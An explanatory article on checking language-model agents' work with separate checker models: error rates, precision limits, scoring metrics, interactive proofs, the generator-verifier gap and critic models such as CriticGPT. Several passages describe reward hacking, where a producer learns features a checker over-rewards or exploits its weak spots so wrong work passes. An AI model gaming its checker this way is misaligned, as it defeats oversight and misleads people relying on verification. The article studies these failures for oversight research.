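# Checking the outputs of language-model agents with separate models: critics, debate and interactive proofs

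## What a checker model does and how its errors are measured

A checker model is a language model that assesses another model's output. The demand for checkers comes mostly from agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results, to produce a piece of software, a mathematical proof or a research report. People can check such work themselves if they understand it and there isn't too much of it. Volume is already a problem in software. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose by 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. Understanding is the harder problem, since extra time may not help a reviewer who is worse at the task than the model under review.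 Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

In the simplest arrangement, one model, the producer, does the work and a checker gives a verdict on it. A critic instead writes objections for someone else to weigh. In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In an interactive proof, the checking side asks questions that are likely to expose a false claim. The value of each arrangement depends on how often its final verdict accepts incorrect work and how often it rejects correct work.

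### One patch, one verdict

Shen and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement on 90 patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a Python web framework. Coding agents had written the patches in response to issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The checker was one of three of Anthropic's Claude models. It received the text of the issue and a copy of the code with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix. It then returned pass or fail, with reasons.

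All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's own tests. A stricter set of tests, which the authors then corrected against written rules, classified 55 as wrong and 35 as right. Claude Opus 5.5, at its default effort setting, accepted 33 of the 35 right patches and 26 of the 55 wrong ones.

The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, here 33 out of 35, or 0.94. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 26 out of 55, or 0.47. Across three models and three effort settings, f ranged from 0.45 to 0.78 and t from 0.80 to 0.94.

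Part of the high false acceptance rate may reflect disagreement about what the task required. The authors later had Claude Opus 5.5, itself one of the three checkers under test, compare the failing tests with the issues. It judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the issue did not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, and that 14 more were unclear. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 had described the defect. Two of the three authors also work for a company whose product puts an AI reviewer in front of every code change, although their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favour such a product.

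Checkers can also reject valid work, so one error rate alone can give a false picture of a checker. In *VerifierBench* (2026), programs that 19 models wrote to check the work of agents rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that models acting as checkers lean towards accepting, but it also lists one that accepted 2.0% of bad answers and rejected 39.2% of good ones.

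### Three uses of a verdict

The Django experiment is a case of filtering: each output comes in alone, and the checker lets it through or stops it.

A checker can also choose among several attempts at the same task. In an experiment from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three different models each wrote a patch for every issue in SWE-bench Verified, and a checker picked one of the three. The average patch was right 76.1% of the time and the checker's pick 78.2%. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so the checker gained about a quarter of what was there to gain. ("Right" here means passing the benchmark's own tests, which all 55 of the wrong Django patches had also passed.)

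The remaining use of a checker is to supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In Gupta and Joshi's variant, the model writes a group of answers to one question, the checker gives each answer a 1 or a 0, and an answer counts as good to the extent that its score exceeds the group's average. Other set-ups use fractional rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) averages eight independent votes from a judge model, so an answer with six votes in its favour gets 0.75.

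This procedure doesn't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones. If the checker's errors are random, right answers receive an average reward of t and wrong answers f. As long as t is larger, training still pushes towards right answers, but with a weaker signal. Errors that depend on some feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the producer can learn to supply that feature. If the checker gives too much reward for a confident tone, the producer will come to use that tone heavily over thousands of training steps. Raising the checker's reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. Averaging eight votes doesn't prevent it, because an error shared by all eight remains in the average.

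### How many accepted outputs are right

Someone who relies on a filter mostly wants to know what share of the accepted outputs is right, which depends on t, f and the producer.

Let p be the producer's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Of all outputs, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. Among the accepted outputs, the share that is right is therefore

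pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 judges 1,000 outputs from a producer with p = 0.30, it accepts 270 of the 300 right outputs and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. About 66% of the 410 outputs it accepts are right. On 1,000 outputs from a harder task, where p = 0.05, the same checker accepts 45 of the 50 right outputs and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 19% of what it accepts is right. The share falls because more of the outputs are wrong, even though t and f are the same.

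Before checking, the odds that an output is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 4.5 for this checker, so at p = 0.05 they go from 1:19 to 4.5:19. For 90% of accepted outputs to be right at this p, the multiplier would have to be 171, which with t = 0.9 means a false acceptance rate f of about 0.5%. For a filter on hard tasks, lowering f therefore helps much more than raising t. At p = 0.05, raising t from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the share of accepted outputs that are right from 19% to 21%, whereas halving f increases it to 32%.

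Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the producer's accuracy from this share and call the difference "verifier gain". In the worked example, the gain is 36 percentage points at p = 0.30 and 14 points at p = 0.05. It is smaller for the Django patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the agent-written patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, so 83.3% would be right with no checker. Opus 5.5 at its default setting raises this to 90.9%, a gain of 7.6 points. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, it would raise the share from 50% to 66.6%.

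The same expression limits how much a checker can help when it chooses among several attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls it a "precision ceiling". If a system draws independent attempts at a task and submits a random one from those the checker accepts, its chance of success never rises above this ceiling, however many attempts it draws.

The formula is always correct for a batch of outputs that has already been labelled. It becomes a forecast when people measure t and f on one batch and apply them to another, and that forecast can be badly wrong because the two rates are not fixed properties of a checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the same model checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak producer but only 17% of those from a strong one, which raised its false acceptance rate from 0.32 to 0.83. The rates also vary between tasks, and Iyengar found that forecasts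 that pool them across tasks are biased because judges' accuracy depends on how hard the task is.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation

Experiments on checkers often report a single score instead of the two rates. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be a misleading choice. On the harder task above, the checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 gives a correct verdict on 805 of 1,000 outputs, while one that rejects every output without reading it gives a correct verdict on 950. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) makes the general point that on unbalanced data, accuracy overstates the performance of a classifier that favours the larger class.

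Macro-F1 deals with this by scoring the two verdicts separately. For "accept", precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall is the share of right outputs that the checker accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. "Reject" gets its own F1 score in the same way, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. A checker that never accepts anything has an F1 of zero for "accept", so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 because judges who hear only one model argue for its own answer tend to agree with it, and accuracy can reward a judge for sticking to one verdict. A second, less common score is also called macro-F1, and Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the two can differ by as much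 as 0.5. Elasky and colleagues use the version described here.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between verdict and truth when both can only be yes or no. Write TP for right outputs accepted, FN for right outputs rejected, FP for wrong outputs accepted and TN for wrong outputs rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

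The Matthews correlation is 1 when every verdict is correct, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 on average for a checker that tosses a coin. For a checker that always gives the same verdict, the formula yields zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman argue for setting the value to 0 in that case too. Kenton and colleagues chose this score to track reward hacking during training. They count a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers as hacking, because it means the reward is becoming a less accurate measure of what it should measure. The score uses all four counts, so it can be used to detect a judge that has become either too lenient or too harsh.

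For the checker from the worked example and for one that rejects everything, the scores come out as follows.

| Checker | Producer's accuracy p | Accuracy of verdicts | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Rejects everything | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Rejects everything | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0 |

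Both of the better scores are higher for the useful checker than for the useless one at either level of difficulty, but they also fall sharply as p falls, even though t and f stay the same. Opitz shows that macro-F1 in general shifts with the mix of right and wrong cases. Equally good checkers may therefore get a macro-F1 of 0.6 in one experiment and 0.8 in another, so comparisons are safest within one experiment, on the same outputs.

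### Interactive proofs and oracles

All of these measures are averages over a collected set of outputs. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, instead assume a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The prover makes a claim, and a verifier with far less power asks it questions before accepting or rejecting the claim. The exchange counts as a proof if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover gets the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get the verifier to accept a false claim with more than a small probability.

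The standard toy example has a colour-blind verifier and two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier holds one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can see the answer and is right every time, which gives completeness. If the colours are the same, any prover, however capable, can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is about one in a million, so a prover who is right in every round gives the verifier strong evidence of a difference he cannot see.

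Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give an example closer to office work in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw from a list of J requirements finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says in its defence. This guarantee can be weak. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, it takes 299 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so the organizer would do better to check the whole list. The ball test is much faster because a false claim has an even chance of failing in every round. Much of the work in designing interactive proofs is restating a claim so that, if it is false, a large share of the possible checks will fail.

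Completeness resembles a high true acceptance rate, and soundness resembles a low false acceptance rate. But soundness must hold whatever strategy the producer uses, while a benchmark measures the false acceptance rate only on the outputs it contains. A model checker with a false acceptance rate of f = 0.2 on a benchmark may therefore accept nearly everything from a producer that has learned its weak spots. Zhang and colleagues let a model do the checking in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit against every strategy.

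Checking some claims requires answering a question that no available program can settle, such as whether a summary is fair to its source. Theorists represent the source of such answers as an oracle, which a computation can query in a single step but not inspect. The oracle can be a large database or human judgment. As Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat a task as a computation that occasionally asks a person for a judgment, and they let those judgments define what is correct. The person therefore cannot be wrong in such a model, and the aim is to catch a false claim while asking the person few questions. A result is said to relativize if it holds whatever oracle the computation consults. This property matters here because many proof techniques depend on examining the individual steps of a computation, and a step that consists of asking a person cannot be examined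 in this way.

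## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A weaker or cheaper model is worth using as a checker only if judging the work takes less ability than doing it. Many people expect this to be true in general, and their expectation has a precise basis in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem requires.

The standard example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the lines that visits every point exactly once. A computer can check a proposed trip through 20 points in about 20 look-ups, by confirming that every point appears once and that a line joins each point to the next. Finding a trip is much harder. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips through 20 points, and although search methods can avoid trying most of them,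 nobody knows one that is fast on every large graph. Fast here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check fast, and P is the class it can solve fast. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, in which case no fast method for finding Hamiltonian cycles exists.

Language models can show the same asymmetry. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters on pairs of routes, one a valid Hamiltonian cycle and one not. They scored each route by how much more likely the model had become to write it since training began. On new graphs, the valid route scored higher in 99.3% of pairs. Yet when the model had to write routes itself, it produced no valid ones, even for the graphs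 it had trained on. They also prove that this combination is possible. If a valid route's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its score is high, but the model will still practically never write it.

The 99.3% result is for pairs, however, in which one route is guaranteed to be valid, whereas a filter has to judge single answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that such a guarantee makes the task easier. Anyone who can judge single answers can also pick the right one from a list, but someone who can pick from a list can't necessarily judge a single answer, which may be wrong.

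### Tasks with many right answers

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as with the Hamiltonian cycle, but for some tasks checking is harder. Chandak and colleagues compare the two by asking when a perfect solver for one could also do the other. If a question has exactly one right answer, checking is at most as hard as producing, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare a candidate with it.

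This argument fails when many answers are right, because a candidate that differs from the checker's own answer may also be right. Producing a right answer also gets easier, because random guessing finds one sooner. If a tenth of all possible answers are right, it takes ten guesses on average.

Their example is the task of producing two graphs with different structures. The producer can hand in one graph with three lines and another with four. But someone judging an arbitrary pair must rule out every way of matching the points that would make the graphs identical, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all pairs. Computer programs are a more extreme case. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

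How hard an answer is to check depends on how complicated the boundary between right and wrong answers is. A large number of right answers doesn't always make checking hard. Half of all whole numbers are odd, but you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit. Agents' work is harder to check because most requests for software or a report have many acceptable results and no simple rule that separates them from the unacceptable ones.

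Extra information can make the check easier. In some optimization problems, the producer can attach a second set of numbers that proves its solution is the best possible. A reference answer helps even more. Chandak and colleagues had models grade answers to difficult competition mathematics and measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with them. But a reference answer exists only if someone has already done the task, so none is available when an agent does new work.

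### The generator-verifier gap

How hard a task is in theory does not tell us how well a particular model checks it. The generator-verifier gap is, loosely, how much better a model is at telling right answers from wrong ones than at producing right ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. Let J(f) be the average score of producer f's answers, and let J(f, g) be the average after checker g has filtered or reweighted them. Then

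gap(f, g) = J(f, g) − J(f).

If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 55% of the answers it approves are right, its gap is 15 percentage points. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the verifier gain from the previous section, except that Song and colleagues compute it for each question and then average the results. They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In this example, that would be 15 out of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. The gap describes a particular combination of checker, producer and task.

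Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and then judged each of them once. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have less room to improve.

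Two other tasks, trivia and 4-by-4 Sudoku, produced more surprising results. 4-by-4 Sudoku is a small version of a puzzle that, like the Hamiltonian cycle, is easy to check and hard to solve in general. For three Qwen2 models, accuracy (in per cent) and the gap (in percentage points) were as follows.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
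| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Filtering barely improved accuracy on trivia at any model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that doesn't know a fact has no other way to check it. On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the smaller models, even though checking a solution is simple in principle. The researchers suspect that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but very little checked Sudoku. Complexity theory establishes that an easy checking procedure exists, but a language model still has to carry it out correctly.

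A later experiment complicates the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell a true statement of a fact from a false one before they could state the fact themselves. This gap usually closed as training went on. When training then switched to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

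GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognize nor produce facts with little online coverage. They could recognize but not produce facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both when there was a lot of coverage.

The two experiments disagree about whether the gap exists for facts, but they measure different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied plausible wrong answers, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which are presumably the ones it finds most convincing. A model may well reject someone else's mistake and accept its own. The gap in the 2026 experiment also appears only in a middle range of familiarity, so an average over many trivia questions could hide it.

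Davidson and colleagues also found that a model trained on a changed answer to an old question switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker that relies on memory could therefore approve a report that contains an outdated figure, even if it would give the current figure when asked.

Checking can also be easier than producing when no answer is strictly right. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small models each write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories against others from the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time. Their advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the larger model. Because the judge was also a language model, the result could partly reflect preferences that the models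 share.

### Self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could judge their own answers to reasoning problems well enough to improve them without outside feedback. When the models of the time reviewed and revised their answers, they struggled to correct themselves and sometimes made the answers worse.

Revision can lower accuracy even when the review that guides it is informative. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. On review it flags 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 8 of the 80 right ones. If it then fixes 3 of the 10 and spoils 4 of the 8, it ends up with 79 right answers. The review was informative because it flagged half of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones.

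Researchers still disagreed about whether models can correct themselves. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts the earlier result in its title, while the full title of *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) refers to a "self-correction blind spot". The measurements of the gap suggest a way to reconcile some of these claims. A model can benefit from filtering its own answers if its verdicts correlate with the truth. Song and colleagues note that filtering is certain to help if the correlation is positive on every question. Revising a single answer also requires the model to find the mistake, replace it with something better, and leave right answers alone. Larger models can therefore gain from choosing among their own attempts even if they are poor at repairing any one of them.

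The gain from choosing also shrinks quickly when models are trained on the answers they have approved. When Song and colleagues did this repeatedly, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in large and small models alike. The answers also became less varied, probably because the models failed to recognize some rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones.

### Stronger producers make errors that are harder to catch

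*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on how checking depends on both the model that answers and the model that checks. The study used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each one check answers from all 15. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. All had known answers, which the checkers did not see. Each checker reasoned in writing and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

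Most checkers accepted more than 70% of right answers from almost every producer, and close to 100% from the strongest producers. But they rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as producers got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, which matches the fall that Gupta and Joshi cite. Even if this checker accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 3.1 for the weaker producer and by only 1.2 for the stronger one.

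Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, to guard against the possibility that stronger producers fail only on harder problems. They attribute the remaining difference to the kinds of errors producers make. Weak producers often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong producer may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the result looks sound. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model count obvious errors, the count fell as producers got stronger. That model can also make mistakes, but the explanation fits the examples they read.

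Checkers recognized right answers less often on harder problems, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that the checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems their own solution was often wrong, which led them to reject right answers. Among the wrongful rejections on harder problems, 39.1% contained such a mistake. A checker that works this way doesn't benefit from checking being easier than producing an answer, because it produces an answer of its own.

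A stronger checker helps, but it helps least when problems are hard or the producer is strong, which is where help is most needed. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy (the average of the rates at which the checker accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones) rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve such problems. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two subjects it barely rose. When the producer was strong, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than a model with 7 billion parameters, and neither raised the accuracy of the answers by more than about 10 points.

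Checkers helped most when the model producing the answers was fairly weak. On 181 of the easier mathematics problems, a 27-billion-parameter model led a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterward.

All of these models are now old, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current ones. The pattern seems more likely to hold. Zhou and colleagues found it again in models that reason at length and in a checker with 235 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank as producers got stronger while the checker stayed the same. In October 2026, Iyengar also reported that wrong outputs from stronger producers pass fixed checks more often, and recommended remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the producer changes.

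### Why more samples don't make a checker more precise

An unreliable producer can retry until an answer passes the check. This works with a perfect checker, provided the producer has some chance of success. If the checker is imperfect, the precision ceiling from the previous section still applies, because each answer that passes is as likely to be wrong as the last one that passed.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the consequences of imperfect checking in programming. Models wrote at least 200 solutions for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The exercises' original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined which solutions were correct. Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, this happened so often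 that even unlimited tries couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Over a set of tasks, extra attempts can even lower precision. Suppose the checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 judges answers to 100 easy tasks, which the producer gets right 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 2% of the time. After one attempt at each task, the checker has accepted about 74 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If the producer instead retries each task until an answer passes, the totals are about 103 right and 97 wrong. Most of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so about three quarters of the later acceptances come from hard tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong.

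The number of attempts worth making therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right solution a value of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Their tests never rejected a right solution, so a checker that rejects some right solutions as well as passing wrong ones would do worse.

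This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger producers' errors are more likely to get through, because the two groups use different denominators. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing answers that are wrong. Suppose a weak producer is right 30% of the time, and its checker passes 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 32% of wrong ones (f = 0.32). About 55% of the answers that pass are right. For a strong producer that is right 80% of the time, with t = 1 and f = 0.83, about 83% of the answers that pass are right. The strong producer's accepted answers are more reliable, but the checker adds only 3 points to their accuracy, compared with 25 for the weak producer.

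### Checking partial outputs

Checking unfinished work can in theory save an enormous amount of effort compared with checking only finished answers, which identifies successes but doesn't improve the next attempt. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their checker reports whether the text so far can still be completed into a valid answer.

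In the simplest example, the only valid output is a string of D zeros, and the model picks 0 or 1 at random for each token. If the checker sees only complete strings, the model needs 2^D attempts on average, each D tokens long. If the checker can reject a wrong token immediately, the model needs two tries per position on average, or 2D tokens in total. For a string of 20 zeros, this reduces the average number of tokens generated from about 21 million to 40.

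The result assumes a perfect checker of partial work, and such a checker may be as hard to build as a perfect producer. Botta and colleagues also consider the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers, while finding a choice that works is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. With a perfect checker of partial choices, anyone could solve the problem in at most two queries per number, by asking whether the choices so far can still lead to the right total. A fast checker of this kind would therefore make the problem fast to solve, which is impossible if P and NP differ.

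In practice, people have to train an approximate checker instead. Botta and colleagues trained one to assess partly written test cases for Python functions, and let the model writing them erase its last few tokens when the checker rejected the output. This gave more accurate and more varied results with less computation than the standard methods they tested. But the guarantee does not apply to a trained checker, and Botta and colleagues expect it to be less accurate on partial outputs that differ from its training data.

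## Critic models that write objections

The name "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, which has used trained checkers of unfinished work for decades. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the system can still expect from its current situation, or state. The estimate for a state s is a single number, V(s).

The critic lets the actor learn from each action instead of waiting for the end of the task. If an action leads from state s to state s′ and earns a reward r, the actor receives the feedback

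δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means the action went better than the critic predicted.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and earns a reward of 1 at the end if the program works, and nothing before that. The critic's estimate is V(s) = 0.40. The agent is equally likely to run the failing test or start editing, and it runs the test. The output points to the faulty line, and the critic's estimate rises to V(s′) = 0.60. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the feedback is 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.14.

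*Chapter 17 Actor-Critic Methods*, a teaching text, gives the rules for updating the actor and the critic from δ. The actor changes its parameters by α · δ · ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action and α is a learning rate. This makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The critic changes V(s) by δ times its own learning rate. If the actor keeps one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of running the test from 50% to 53.5%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.414. If the test output had been useless and V(s′) had been 0.20, δ would have been −0.22, and the probability of running the test would have fallen to 44.5%.

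Real rewards eventually correct a critic of this kind. When the repaired program fails, a reward of 0 enters the formula and lowers the estimates for the steps that led there. But a person who doubts the program can do little with an estimate of 0.60, because it doesn't identify anything to look up or test. A text critic might instead write that the program crashes on an empty list, which anyone can test by running the program on one. Nothing automatically corrects a false objection, though, so training a text critic requires some way to find out whether its objections are true.

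### Step-by-step reward models

A step-by-step reward model falls between the two kinds of critic. It reads a solution and estimates the probability that each step is right. A common way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities, so four steps rated 0.98, 0.97, 0.35 and 0.90 give a score of 0.30. A judge who sees the separate probabilities knows to look at step three, but still has to work out what is wrong with it.

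What the numbers mean depends on the training data. Some models learn from human labels that mark each step right or wrong. Others learn how often solutions that continue from a given step reach the right final answer, which is V(s) again, with the text so far as the state. The two kinds of number can disagree, because solutions may often reach the right answer after a wrong step, or rarely reach it after a correct one.

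Work of this kind is unusual in examining where an error lies. Most experiments on scalable oversight have tested only whether the judge reaches the right verdict, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws*. They name the step-level studies by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) as exceptions.

### Learning to criticize from people

The simplest way to train a text critic is to have it imitate people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a critic this way, using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers wrote summaries, pointed out flaws in a model's summaries, and judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. A single model learned all of these tasks. In one example, a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and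 the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

They then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Labelers who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers who worked alone.

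These figures could be misleading, since someone who sees eight suggestions may accept a few false ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The people who had written the summaries also judged the critiques, and the number they considered valid rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with help. They considered 71% of critiques valid in the group with help and 73% in the group without, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the ones people wrote alone.

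Written objections alone may miss flaws that a critic model can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The results suggest that the models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques, and the gap showed no clear sign of shrinking in larger models. If that is right, asking a critic a plain yes-or-no question could reveal problems even when it writes no objection.

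### CriticGPT and planted bugs

A critic trained by imitation is limited to the kind of objections people already write. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticizes code. The reward came from people's ratings of its critiques. A rater who can't follow the code can't tell a true objection from a convincing false one, so the critic may learn to write convincing false objections.

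The researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractor who inserted a bug then ranked three model-written critiques along with their own description of it. Because the contractor knew of at least one real bug, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score highly with the reward model. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, though only GPT-4 graded that comparison.

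McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. They don't claim CriticGPT would beat the best human reviewers.

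They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic clearly helped direct attention to bad answers, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the unaided rater, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to give a lower rating. In about three quarters of the flagged cases, the reviewer did not find a serious problem.

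### Invented flaws

A critic that reports more problems will find more real ones but also invent more. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include any given bug, but also more likely to contain trivial complaints or bugs that did not exist. These false or trivial complaints were much more common in the models' critiques than in human ones, although CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT.

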